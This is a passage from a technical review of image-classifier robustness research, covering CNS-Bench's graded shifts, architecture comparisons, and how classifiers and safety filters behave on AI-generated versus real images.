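CNS-Bench keeps a series only if all its images pass the filter, so it has the same number of images at every strength. This makes the comparison between strengths fair, but it removes 54% of the series. A series whose object disappears at strength 2.5 was probably already harder than average at 1.5, so removing it may make the accuracy curves too flat.

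### What does a strength of 2 mean?

The strength is a multiplier on the adapter's weights and doesn't correspond to a physical quantity such as snow depth or visibility. People who looked for the shift could clearly identify it in 24% of pictures at strength 1.0, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2.0 and 84% at 2.5. Most pictures at strength 1.0 therefore had no obvious shift, which helps to explain why no classifier lost more than about 2 points of accuracy at that strength, averaged over the shifts.

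The steps are also uneven. Measured by CLIP similarity, raising the strength by 0.5 made the shift more visible in only 73% of cases. Serrano-Lozano, Ceylan and colleagues (2026), in *UniSlider*, describe the same problem in image-editing tools with a slider for edit strength. The image may barely change over much of the slider's range, then change abruptly or partly revert. An adapter trained to spread the change evenly did not do so perfectly, so they also rescaled the slider for each image using a measure of visible change. They did not test CNS-Bench's adapters.

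Uneven steps matter most when interpreting failure points. With cartoon style, many classifiers failed abruptly at strength 1.5, whereas failures in snow increased gradually. The classifiers may be more fragile with cartoons, or the pictures may suddenly become cartoons around 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest another possible cause, that "comic book" is itself an ImageNet class. That label is arguably a correct description of a cartoon fox.

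Comparing models at the same strength is safer, because all the models classify the same images. Comparisons with the severity levels of other benchmarks are not meaningful. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) explains that, for fog, some researchers define severity by an algorithm's settings, some by how the image looks to people, and others by the physics of light and distance.

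### Comparing architectures

Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers. Their main score compares a model's loss of accuracy with that of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. If E_s is the error rate at strength s, the score for one shift is

sum over s of (E_s − E_0) for the model / sum over s of (E_s − E_0) for AlexNet

They average this over the 14 shifts. A score of 0.6 means that the model lost about 60% as much accuracy as AlexNet did.

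The table compares five models trained with labels on ImageNet-1k only. VMamba is a state-space model, which reads the image patches in sequence and keeps a running summary instead of relating every patch to every other. DeiT3 is the ViT architecture trained with a newer recipe. The last column compares all of a model's errors, including those on unshifted images, with AlexNet's.

| Model | Accuracy without shift | Accuracy at 2.5 | Relative loss | Relative errors |
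|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba, base | 91% | 80% | 0.574 | 0.371 |
| DeiT3-B/16 | 91% | 79% | 0.610 | 0.396 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 79% | 0.686 | 0.359 |
| ResNet-152 | 89% | 73% | 0.790 | 0.498 |
| ViT-B/16 | 87% | 69% | 0.926 | 0.569 |

CNS-Bench concludes that state-space models are more robust than transformers and convolutional networks, but the evidence is weak. It tested only one state-space model, VMamba, whose accuracy was never more than about a point above DeiT3's. ConvNeXt lost more accuracy than VMamba but started higher, and it made the fewest errors overall. A user who cares about correct answers would choose ConvNeXt unless most images had strong shifts.

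All five models are trained on the same data, and most are similar in size (ResNet-152 has 60 million weights, while ConvNeXt-B and the two transformers have 87 to 89 million). The training recipe varies, and it seems to matter more than the architecture. ViT and DeiT3 share an architecture and a dataset, but their relative-loss scores differ by 0.316, while those of VMamba and ConvNeXt differ by only 0.112.

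Larger models generally lost less accuracy. Within the DeiT3 family, whose models all use the same training data, the score (lower is better) fell from 0.747 with 22 million weights to 0.574 with 304 million, then stayed about the same with 632 million. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy on ordinary images, larger models no longer did better.

CNS-Bench also tested a diffusion classifier, which uses a generative model to find the class that best explains an image. On a smaller set with snow and cartoon shifts, it lost 10.6 points, compared with 7 for an ordinary ViT, so using a generative model evidently didn't make it better at handling generated shifts.

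### When the ranking changes

Averages over all shifts hide some changes in ranking. With painting style, the ViT did better than the other architectures at low strengths and worse at high ones. The order also changed for some other shifts, but with cartoon style it was the same at every strength. This supports the objection to binary tests, at least for some shifts.

CNS-Bench ranks two models differently when their one-sigma confidence intervals don't overlap. This rule is lenient, because two equally accurate models would get different ranks about 16% of the time if their errors were independent. Models usually share some errors on the same images, which makes these false differences rarer, but small changes in rank still deserve little weight.

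Dünkel and colleagues' full results contain a clearer reversal between ConvNeXt-B and CLIP ViT-B/16, which wasn't trained on ImageNet's labels. ConvNeXt leads by 93% to 87% without a shift, but CLIP leads by 81% to 79% at strength 2.5. However, the filter favours CLIP here because it tends to discard pictures that CLIP doesn't match with their class names. The researchers kept ImageNet-trained models out of the filter to avoid favouring them, and the same reasoning makes the scores of CLIP and DINOv2 doubtful.

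### Does self-supervised pretraining help?

Self-supervised pretraining uses images without labels. MAE, for example, learns to fill in hidden patches, while DINO and MoCo v3 learn to give similar vectors to different views of the same image. CNS-Bench compares models that all have the ViT-B/16 architecture and were trained on ImageNet labels after pretraining.

| Training before the final stage | Data for that training | Relative loss |
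|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary ViT) | — | 0.926 |
| Supervised | ImageNet-21k | 0.722 |
| MAE | ImageNet-1k | 0.732 |
| MoCo v3 | ImageNet-1k | 0.669 |
| DINO | ImageNet-1k | 0.636 |

The ordinary ViT and the three self-supervised models are the same size and were trained on the same images, so the improvement from 0.926 is substantial. Dünkel and colleagues also conclude that self-supervision helps more than a larger labelled dataset. This holds for DINO and MoCo v3, but MAE did slightly worse than supervised pretraining on ImageNet-21k.

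The bigger problem is that the supervised baseline is weak. DeiT3-B/16, trained with labels on ImageNet-1k alone, scored 0.610, better than every model in the table. The results show that self-supervised pretraining beats an older supervised recipe, but not whether it beats a good one.

The DINO figure is also uncertain, since the supplement gives 0.676 instead of 0.636. The supplement lists DINO's accuracy as 84% at both 2.0 and 2.5, but the second 84% is probably a misprint, because the reported average implies about 78% at 2.5.

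In the master's thesis *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, Leinberger (2026) found that DINOv2 and DINOv3 also held up better on rendered images than supervised models such as ResNet-50. The two groups also differ in training data, so the result doesn't establish that self-supervision caused the advantage.

### Generated weather and real weather

*OOD-CV* contains real photographs of ten object classes, with separate groups for unusual pose, shape, texture, context and weather. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on its training photographs and tested it on the 500 photographs with unusual weather and on new generated images of the same ten classes. They used CLIP to sort the photographs by type of weather.

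| Weather in the photographs | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 273 | 70.3% |
| Rain | 74 | 66.2% |
| Fog | 24 | 62.5% |
| Uncertain | 129 | 66.7% |

On the generated images, accuracy stayed around 95% up to strength 1.5 and began to fall at 2.0. Even at 3.0, the highest strength in this test, it remained above the accuracy on the photographs, so predictions based on the generated images would have been far too high.

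Fog was the most harmful weather in both sets, but this agreement is weak evidence because there were only 24 photographs of fog. The 95% confidence interval for fog runs from about 43% to 79%, which includes the results for snow and rain.

The researchers attribute the gap to other difficulties in the photographs, such as noise, low resolution and partly hidden objects. One of their figures supports this, because the classifier did about as badly on photographs where CLIP was unsure of the weather as on those that clearly showed snow, rain or fog. If weather caused most of the errors, the uncertain group should have been easier, unless CLIP missed a lot of bad weather. The comparison lacks a control set of photographs from the same sources taken in ordinary weather. Without one, it is unclear whether the generated snow accurately reproduces the effect of snow alone or is too mild.

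The choice of generator can also hide how much weather harms performance. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) tested programs that label every pixel of a street scene, using both generated rain and real rainy photographs. Performance stayed closer to its clear-weather level with two existing sources of artificial rain, so those sources are less useful for finding weaknesses. Training on the paper's own generated rain improved results on real rain.

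Some evidence suggests that the styles in CNS-Bench resemble real ones. Dünkel and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on equal parts generated and ImageNet images. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of real artistic renditions, rose from 27.3% to 37.6%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.2% to 78.1%. The generated styles must therefore share something with real drawings and paintings, but this doesn't show that a model's score on the generated styles predicts its score on real ones.

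Artificial shifts may be better for predicting which images will fail than how many. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied ordinary digital corruptions to ImageNet photographs and measured how much probability 44 classifiers still gave the correct class. They then compared these probabilities with the classifiers' errors on new photographs of the same images, shown on a screen or printed. Testing the 20% of images ranked riskiest by this measure would have found 67% of the failures in mild screen conditions and 45% in mild print conditions. Choosing images by the classifier's confidence on the clean version would have found 58% and 36%, and choosing at random about 20%. CNS-Bench can't be checked this way directly, because the objects in its generated images, such as buses and huskies, never existed.

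### Missing human scores and other gaps

CNS-Bench includes no human accuracy for comparison. If people also failed to recognise a tenth of the objects in the thickest fog, a classifier's 10-point drop would be no cause for concern. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* compares networks with people across the whole range of severity for ordinary corruptions, with severity tied to how much visual information people can still perceive.

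The benchmark also covers only 100 classes. In a check with snow and cartoon style, a ResNet-50 was less accurate across all 1,000 classes than across those 100, but its accuracy dropped by a similar amount. The shifts change style and weather but preserve the layout, so they don't test unusual poses or positions. The researchers show that adapters can be added together, for example to make a cartoon in snow, but they didn't test classifiers on such combinations. PromptAttack's results on minivans suggest that some of the worst errors occur on combinations.

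### Work that followed in 2026

A graded benchmark measures shifts that its makers listed in advance, whereas *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) searches for the harmful property. It edits real images with a diffusion model, uses a question-answering model to find what the failures have in common, and then tests narrower changes. In a driving example, it began by replacing the vehicle ahead, found that colour mattered, and then traced failures to blue, green and teal, although teal was not on the list of colours the researchers had supplied.

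Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, one of whom also worked on CNS-Bench, grade a different shift, which is how unusual an object's company is. They measure this for two kinds of object, a and b, by how often they share a photograph in COCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes:

NPMI(a, b) = log[ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ] / (−log p(a, b))

Here p(a) is the share of photographs containing a, and p(a, b) is the share containing both a and b. The result is positive if the two appear together more often than they would by chance, as toasters and microwaves do, and negative if less often, as with toasters and cars. Unlike an adapter's strength, this scale can be interpreted without reference to the generator.

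On real COCO photographs, models did 5.4 to 11.0 points better when objects appeared with others they usually occur with. Larger models had a smaller gap, but more pretraining data did not reduce it. STRANGE-Bench tests combinations that never occur in COCO's training photographs, such as a toaster with a giraffe. It has 5,523 generated scenes, each containing the tested object and up to five others.

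Pasting objects into training images where they would be unusual narrowed the gap by up to 23.0 points on the generated scenes but by no more than 1.6 points on photographs. Training on generated images had likewise helped much more on ImageNet-D than on the real photographs of ObjectNet.

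## Real and generated images of the same classes compared

Many of the test sets described so far contain generated images. If classifiers make more errors on these images just because a model generated them, part of the error measured on these test sets is not caused by snow, odd backgrounds or rare combinations. To check this, researchers compare photographs and generated images of the same classes in three ways, which are easy to confuse.

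| Experiment | Training images | Test images | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Photographs | Generated images | Whether an ordinary classifier can identify generated objects |
| Transfer | Generated images | Photographs | Whether generated images teach a classifier what real objects look like |
| Detection | Both, labelled "real" or "generated" | Both | Whether a model can tell that an image is generated |

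The result of one experiment is weak evidence about the results of the others. For example, if a generator turned one corner pixel of every picture blue, a detector could tell its pictures from real ones with 100% accuracy, but an object classifier would probably be as accurate as before.

### Recognising objects in generated images

In *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, Bansal and Grover (2023) used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate a counterpart to ImageNet's validation set, with 50,000 images of the same 1,000 classes. They also filtered both sets, keeping only images with a high enough CLIP similarity to the text "a photo of a" plus the class name.

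| Model | Photographs | Generated | Photographs, filtered | Generated, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 (a convolutional network) | 79.3% | 55.9% | 90.8% | 73.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | 88.5% | 66.2% | 94.4% | 82.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 81.3% | 64.1% | 90.7% | 78.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, no further training | 68.3% | 71.9% | 83.1% | 85.6% |
| ResNeXt-101, trained on both kinds of image | 80.4% | 89.0% | 91.0% | 97.0% |

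The ViT's accuracy was 22 points lower on the generated images, but these also differed from ImageNet in style. The prompts came from a list of 80 templates for CLIP, including "a sketch of", "the origami" and "a tattoo of". Some generated images also did not show the class. Twenty people found the class in 86% of the generated images and 96% of the photographs. If the ViT recognised visible objects equally well in both sets, its accuracy would still drop to about 79%, which would account for 9 of the 22 points. This is a rough estimate, because people judged only ten images from each source.

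Without fine-tuning, CLIP was slightly more accurate on the generated images than on the photographs. Bansal and Grover point out that Stable Diffusion encodes its prompts with CLIP's text encoder, so its images may be unusually easy for CLIP to classify. CLIP's training data probably also included many web images of sketches and toys. Fine-tuning on ImageNet raised CLIP's accuracy on photographs by 13 points and lowered it on generated images by 8, so some of the difficulty of generated images comes from specialising in ImageNet's kind of photograph.

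The ResNeXt-101 trained on both real and generated images reached 89.0% accuracy on the generated ones. This doesn't prove that 89% of them have correct labels, because a network can learn a generator's mistakes. If Stable Diffusion drew birds for the construction crane class, the network would learn to label those birds as construction cranes.

Newer generators and plainer prompts give a much smaller drop. For *GenSyn10*, Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026) generated 60,000 images of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs of animals and vehicles. They asked three generators from late 2025 (FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512) for realistic photographs and shrank the results to the same size. They tested 17 classifiers trained to recognise the ten classes in photographs. The table shows the drops for seven of these classifiers, in percentage points.

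| Model | First trained on | CIFAR-10 | GenSyn10 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 93.66% | 84.73% | 8.93 |
| DenseNet-121 | CIFAR-10 | 94.06% | 86.39% | 7.67 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet-1k | 97.70% | 95.57% | 2.13 |
| DenseNet-201 | ImageNet-1k | 96.14% | 94.24% | 1.90 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | ImageNet-1k | 98.47% | 96.71% | 1.76 |
| ViT-B/16 | A larger ImageNet | 94.97% | 92.77% | 2.20 |
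| Swin-Base | A larger ImageNet | 98.83% | 96.86% | 1.97 |

Khan and colleagues suggest that attention helps, since transformers and modern hybrids generally did better than older convolutional networks. Pretraining explains the pattern at least as well. The seven models apparently trained on CIFAR-10 alone lost 8.1 points on average, while the ten pretrained on a version of ImageNet lost 3.0. DenseNet-201, a purely convolutional network, lost slightly less than the ViT. The pretrained models also received enlarged copies of the images, so pretraining may not account for the whole difference.

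Even the drop of about 2 points mixes several effects. The prompts combine classes and scenes at random, so they can pair a ship with a forest clearing, and a fifth of them specify difficulties such as blur or a partly hidden object. Both make the generated images harder to classify. But every prompt also specifies one main subject in sharp focus, which makes the images easier to classify. Shrinking the images removes most of their fine texture, so the result might differ at full size. The published recognition scores combine all three generators, so they can't show whether one of them caused most of the errors.

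Other evidence suggests that ordinary generated objects are easy to recognise. CLIP scored about 95% on ImageNet-D's images before they were filtered to keep those that models misclassified. *LMM4LMM* (2025) checked whether four generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and DALL-E 3, had drawn the single object in a prompt. People accepted 96% to 100% of the images, a multimodal model accepted 94% to 100%, and an object detector found the object every time. These are pass rates, so they don't show that people and models agreed on each image. When prompts specified the relative position of two objects, people accepted only 37% to 49% of the images. Generators may therefore rarely fail to draw the requested object in simple tests, but still often arrange objects wrongly in complicated ones.

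Models can also rank similarly on real and generated images. *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* (2025) tested several CLIP models on ImageNet's validation photographs and on a generated version of them, and the models' ranking stayed largely the same. The generated version drew on the original photographs because prompts with only class names had produced very uniform pictures.

### Training on generated images

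Generated images that a classifier recognises easily can still be poor training material. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) used each of 13 generators to make 500 training images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, with only the class name as the prompt. They trained a new ResNet-50 on each set, then tested it on real photographs and on new images from the same generator. The table shows nine of the 14 training sets, including the one with real photographs.

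| Source of the training images | Released | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on the generator's own images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | | 73.0% | |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 2023 | 10.3% | 99.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 28.2% | 77.6% |
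| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The network trained on Qwen's images classified Qwen's images almost perfectly, but it was far worse on real images than the network trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5's. If every generated goldfish is bright orange, seen from the side and centred on a plain background, a network can succeed on generated images by learning just those features, and then miss a pale goldfish in a murky pond. A developer who tested only on generated images would choose Qwen over Stable Diffusion 1.5 and get the worse classifier. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) also warns that developers who select models using synthetic data alone can miss poor accuracy on real images.

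The decline over time is uneven, since Stable Diffusion 3.0 was more useful than two older generators. The fast versions of three generators, which need fewer steps per image, did 3 to 20 points worse than the originals, so speeding up a generator seems to cause a separate decline. Adamkiewicz and colleagues used the same setting for how closely each generator followed the prompt, and tuning it for each one might change their ranking. They found a similar decline with three other architectures and in two other tasks, locating objects and outlining them, but these tasks reused the same generated images and so don't provide independent evidence about the generators.

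### Why newer generators did worse

Adamkiewicz and colleagues blame two faults in newer generators, which draw textures and other fine details less faithfully and produce a narrower range of pictures, mostly attractive ones with the object in the middle.

To test the role of texture, researchers trained one kind of network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels and another limited to depth maps, which show shapes without colour or texture. The gap between training on generated images and training on photographs was much larger for the patch network than for the depth-map network. It was also larger for networks given only the finest details of an image than for those given only its coarse features.

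For variety, they measured coverage:

coverage = (real images with at least one generated image close by) / (all real images)

"Close by" refers to distance between CLIP image vectors. A second measure, density, counts how many generated images lie near real ones. Suppose there are 100 real photographs of umbrellas and 500 generated images that all closely resemble the same ten photographs. Density would be high, but coverage would be only 10%. High coverage with low density was associated with better accuracy on photographs, and many of the least useful generators had high density.

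One of their experiments suggests that texture is the smaller problem. Most of these generators first produce a compressed image, which a decoder then turns into pixels. The researchers compressed and decoded real photographs with the components from three generators and trained networks on the results. Accuracy fell from 73.0% to 70.5% with Stable Diffusion 1.5's components, 69.7% with Stable Diffusion XL's and 70.6% with Flux's. For networks given only fine details, it fell from 51.6% to about 37%. The decoders therefore damage fine detail, but ordinary networks mostly don't need it. Flux's decoder also did no more harm than Stable Diffusion 1.5's, although networks trained on Flux-dev's generated images scored 26 points lower. The decline with generated images must therefore come mainly from what the generators produce before decoding, which could still include worse textures.

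The evidence for variety is stronger. When the researchers replaced the class names with detailed captions, accuracy on photographs and coverage both rose, especially for generators that had done badly. The patch network hardly improved, so better textures can't explain the gain. In another test, they used 100 captions per class instead of 500 and generated five images from each. Results worsened most for the generators that had benefited most from captions. However, a language model had written the captions from the real training photographs, so they also carried information about what ImageNet looks like. Someone without real photographs would have to invent that variety. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025) also supports the variety explanation, finding that varied prompts and layouts produced better object detectors when real data was scarce.

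Variety in training images isn't enough if the labels are wrong. In *SELECT* (Feuer, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a network trained on Stable Diffusion images scored 23.7% on ImageNet, compared with 55.7% to 59.6% for training on photographs retrieved from the web with CLIP and 77.9% for ImageNet's own training set. Generating one variation of each ImageNet photograph should have preserved much of the variety, but it raised the score only to 25.2%. Bansal and Grover had used a similar method to produce variations that were slightly more diverse than real photographs, as measured with CLIP, but people found the right class in only 54% of them.

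Generated images are more useful as an addition to real ones than as a replacement. Bansal and Grover trained a ResNeXt-50 on ImageNet with and without an equal number of generated images. Accuracy on ImageNet photographs was 78.4% either way. Accuracy on sketches, which the prompts had asked for, rose from 25.0% to 40.1%, but accuracy on ObjectNet's photographs of objects in unusual positions fell from 40.6% to 39.4%. *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks* (2026) likewise found that generated images helped with rare classes, and helped more when added to real images than when used in place of them. It also suggests that too many generated images may distort the training set.

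Fine-tuning on generated images alone can also reduce a network's accuracy on real ones. After fine-tuning on GenSyn10, ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs dropped from 93.7% to 52.0%, while ViT-B/16's stayed at about 95%. This doesn't establish that transformers lose less accuracy, because Khan and colleagues used twice the learning rate for ResNet-50.

### Filters for unsafe images

Companies use image classifiers, many of them trained on real-world images, to block violent, sexual or hateful pictures. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared eight of these classifiers on about 5,000 web images and 5,000 AI-generated ones, mostly from Stable Diffusion. Three of the researchers labelled the images as safe or unsafe. The table shows some of the F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of unsafe images found.

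| Classifier | Type of content | Real-world | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's own filter | Sexual | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NudeNet, trained on real images | Sexual | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded, trained on AI images | Sexual | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| Q16, trained on real images | Violent | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| Q16, trained on real images | Shocking | 0.630 | 0.836 |
| GPT-4V | All | 0.712 | 0.707 |
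| LLaVA | All | 0.426 | 0.634 |

Training data seems to matter, since NudeNet did better on real images and MultiHeaded on generated ones, which matches what each was trained on. However, Q16 was trained on real images and was much better at spotting shocking content in generated ones. The two collections also differ in content, because the generated images came from a gallery of pictures users had chosen to make. Unsafe images made up 36% of the real-world set and 44% of the generated one, and this share affects F1. A filter that finds 80% of unsafe images and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones would score about 0.74 on the first set and 0.78 on the second, even though its error rates are the same on both.

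Qu and colleagues noticed that many of the misclassified images were artistic or were grids of several small pictures. They tested both features on unsafe photographs that the classifiers had recognised, applying an oil-painting style at increasing strength and arranging the photographs in grids. Accuracy generally fell as the style grew stronger and the grids larger. The test used only 17 photographs, and accuracy could only fall because the classifiers had recognised all of them, but the steady decline still suggests that style and layout matter. Neither feature requires AI, as people also paint and make collages.

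Most of the classifiers were also less confident about generated images, which made them easier to fool with small, deliberately designed changes. MultiHeaded kept its correct answer for 51% of real-world images and 41% of generated ones, averaged over four kinds of added noise. It had been trained on generated images and was more accurate on them, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain why it was less robust to noise on those images.

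Later studies have tested newer filters, but few include real images. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three filters with human labels on 400 generated images. Stable Diffusion's filter matched the labels for 59.0% of the images, and a commercial moderation service did so for 89.2%. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) found that three moderation systems did no better than chance at detecting stereotypes in generated images. It suggests that training on real-world images is partly responsible, but it did not test real images, and stereotypes might also be hard to detect in those.

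*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) measured how often four image-editing systems agreed to edit unsafe pictures, both human-made and AI-generated. For three of the systems, the rate differed by less than 2% between the two kinds. This is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it seems, because one of the three had no working safeguards. The other two allowed over 75% of harmless edits to unsafe pictures, so they often didn't react to the picture, whatever its source.

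### Differences that generators share

Detection experiments show that generated images differ from photographs in ways that carry over between generators. Khan and colleagues retrained their 17 networks to distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from GenSyn10 images, with 97% to 99.9% accuracy. Detection accuracy dropped by 4 to 18 points on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which were not in the training data. These results do not measure whether a classifier can recognise the class of a generated image.

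Most of the drop came from a badly placed threshold. The worst network, ConvNeXtV2, missed 42% of the new generator's images, yet it would score a random generated image above a random photograph 99.9% of the time. The cues it had learned also applied to the new generator, so it only needed a lower threshold. But those cues may not come from the generators themselves. All the generated images were shrunk by the same process, which was not used on CIFAR-10's photographs, and a detector could have learned to recognise its traces.

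*Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) avoids this problem by using no generated images for training. It takes a model similar to CLIP and scores an image x as

score(x) = z(x) · [t("an AI-generated image") − t("a real image")]

where z(x) is the image's vector and t gives the vector of a text. Across 24 test sets, this score ranked a generated image above a real one 95.7% of the time on average, better than all 11 trained detectors in the comparison. With CLIP itself, the average scores of the two kinds of image were only 0.3 standard deviations apart, compared with 2.1 and 2.4 for two newer models. An encoder can therefore register that an image is generated, and this alone doesn't stop it from recognising the object.

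Asking a chat model directly whether an image was generated worked less well, at least in 2025. *ThinkFake* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash failed to distinguish real from generated images. The recognition experiments above don't include the large multimodal models of late 2026, so those models' accuracy at identifying objects in matched sets of real and generated images is still unmeasured.

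Each generator also leaves its own traces in the images it makes. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) trained networks to identify which generator made an image. Accuracy was 99.4% even after the researchers cut the images into small squares and shuffled them, and stayed above 99% after they passed every image through the same decoder. With only ten training images per generator, a ResNet-50 was right 61% of the time.

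For object recognition, the most important difference shared across generators is that their images lack variety when prompts contain only a class name. In the study by Adamkiewicz and colleagues, the same network found images from all 13 generators easier to classify than real photographs. The severity depends on the generator and the prompt, and detailed captions reduced the problem. The sketches in Bansal and Grover's test, the oil paintings and grids in UnsafeBench, and the 2-point drop for pretrained models on GenSyn10 depend even more on the particular prompts and collections. A drop measured with one generator and one style of prompt therefore poorly predicts the drop with another.
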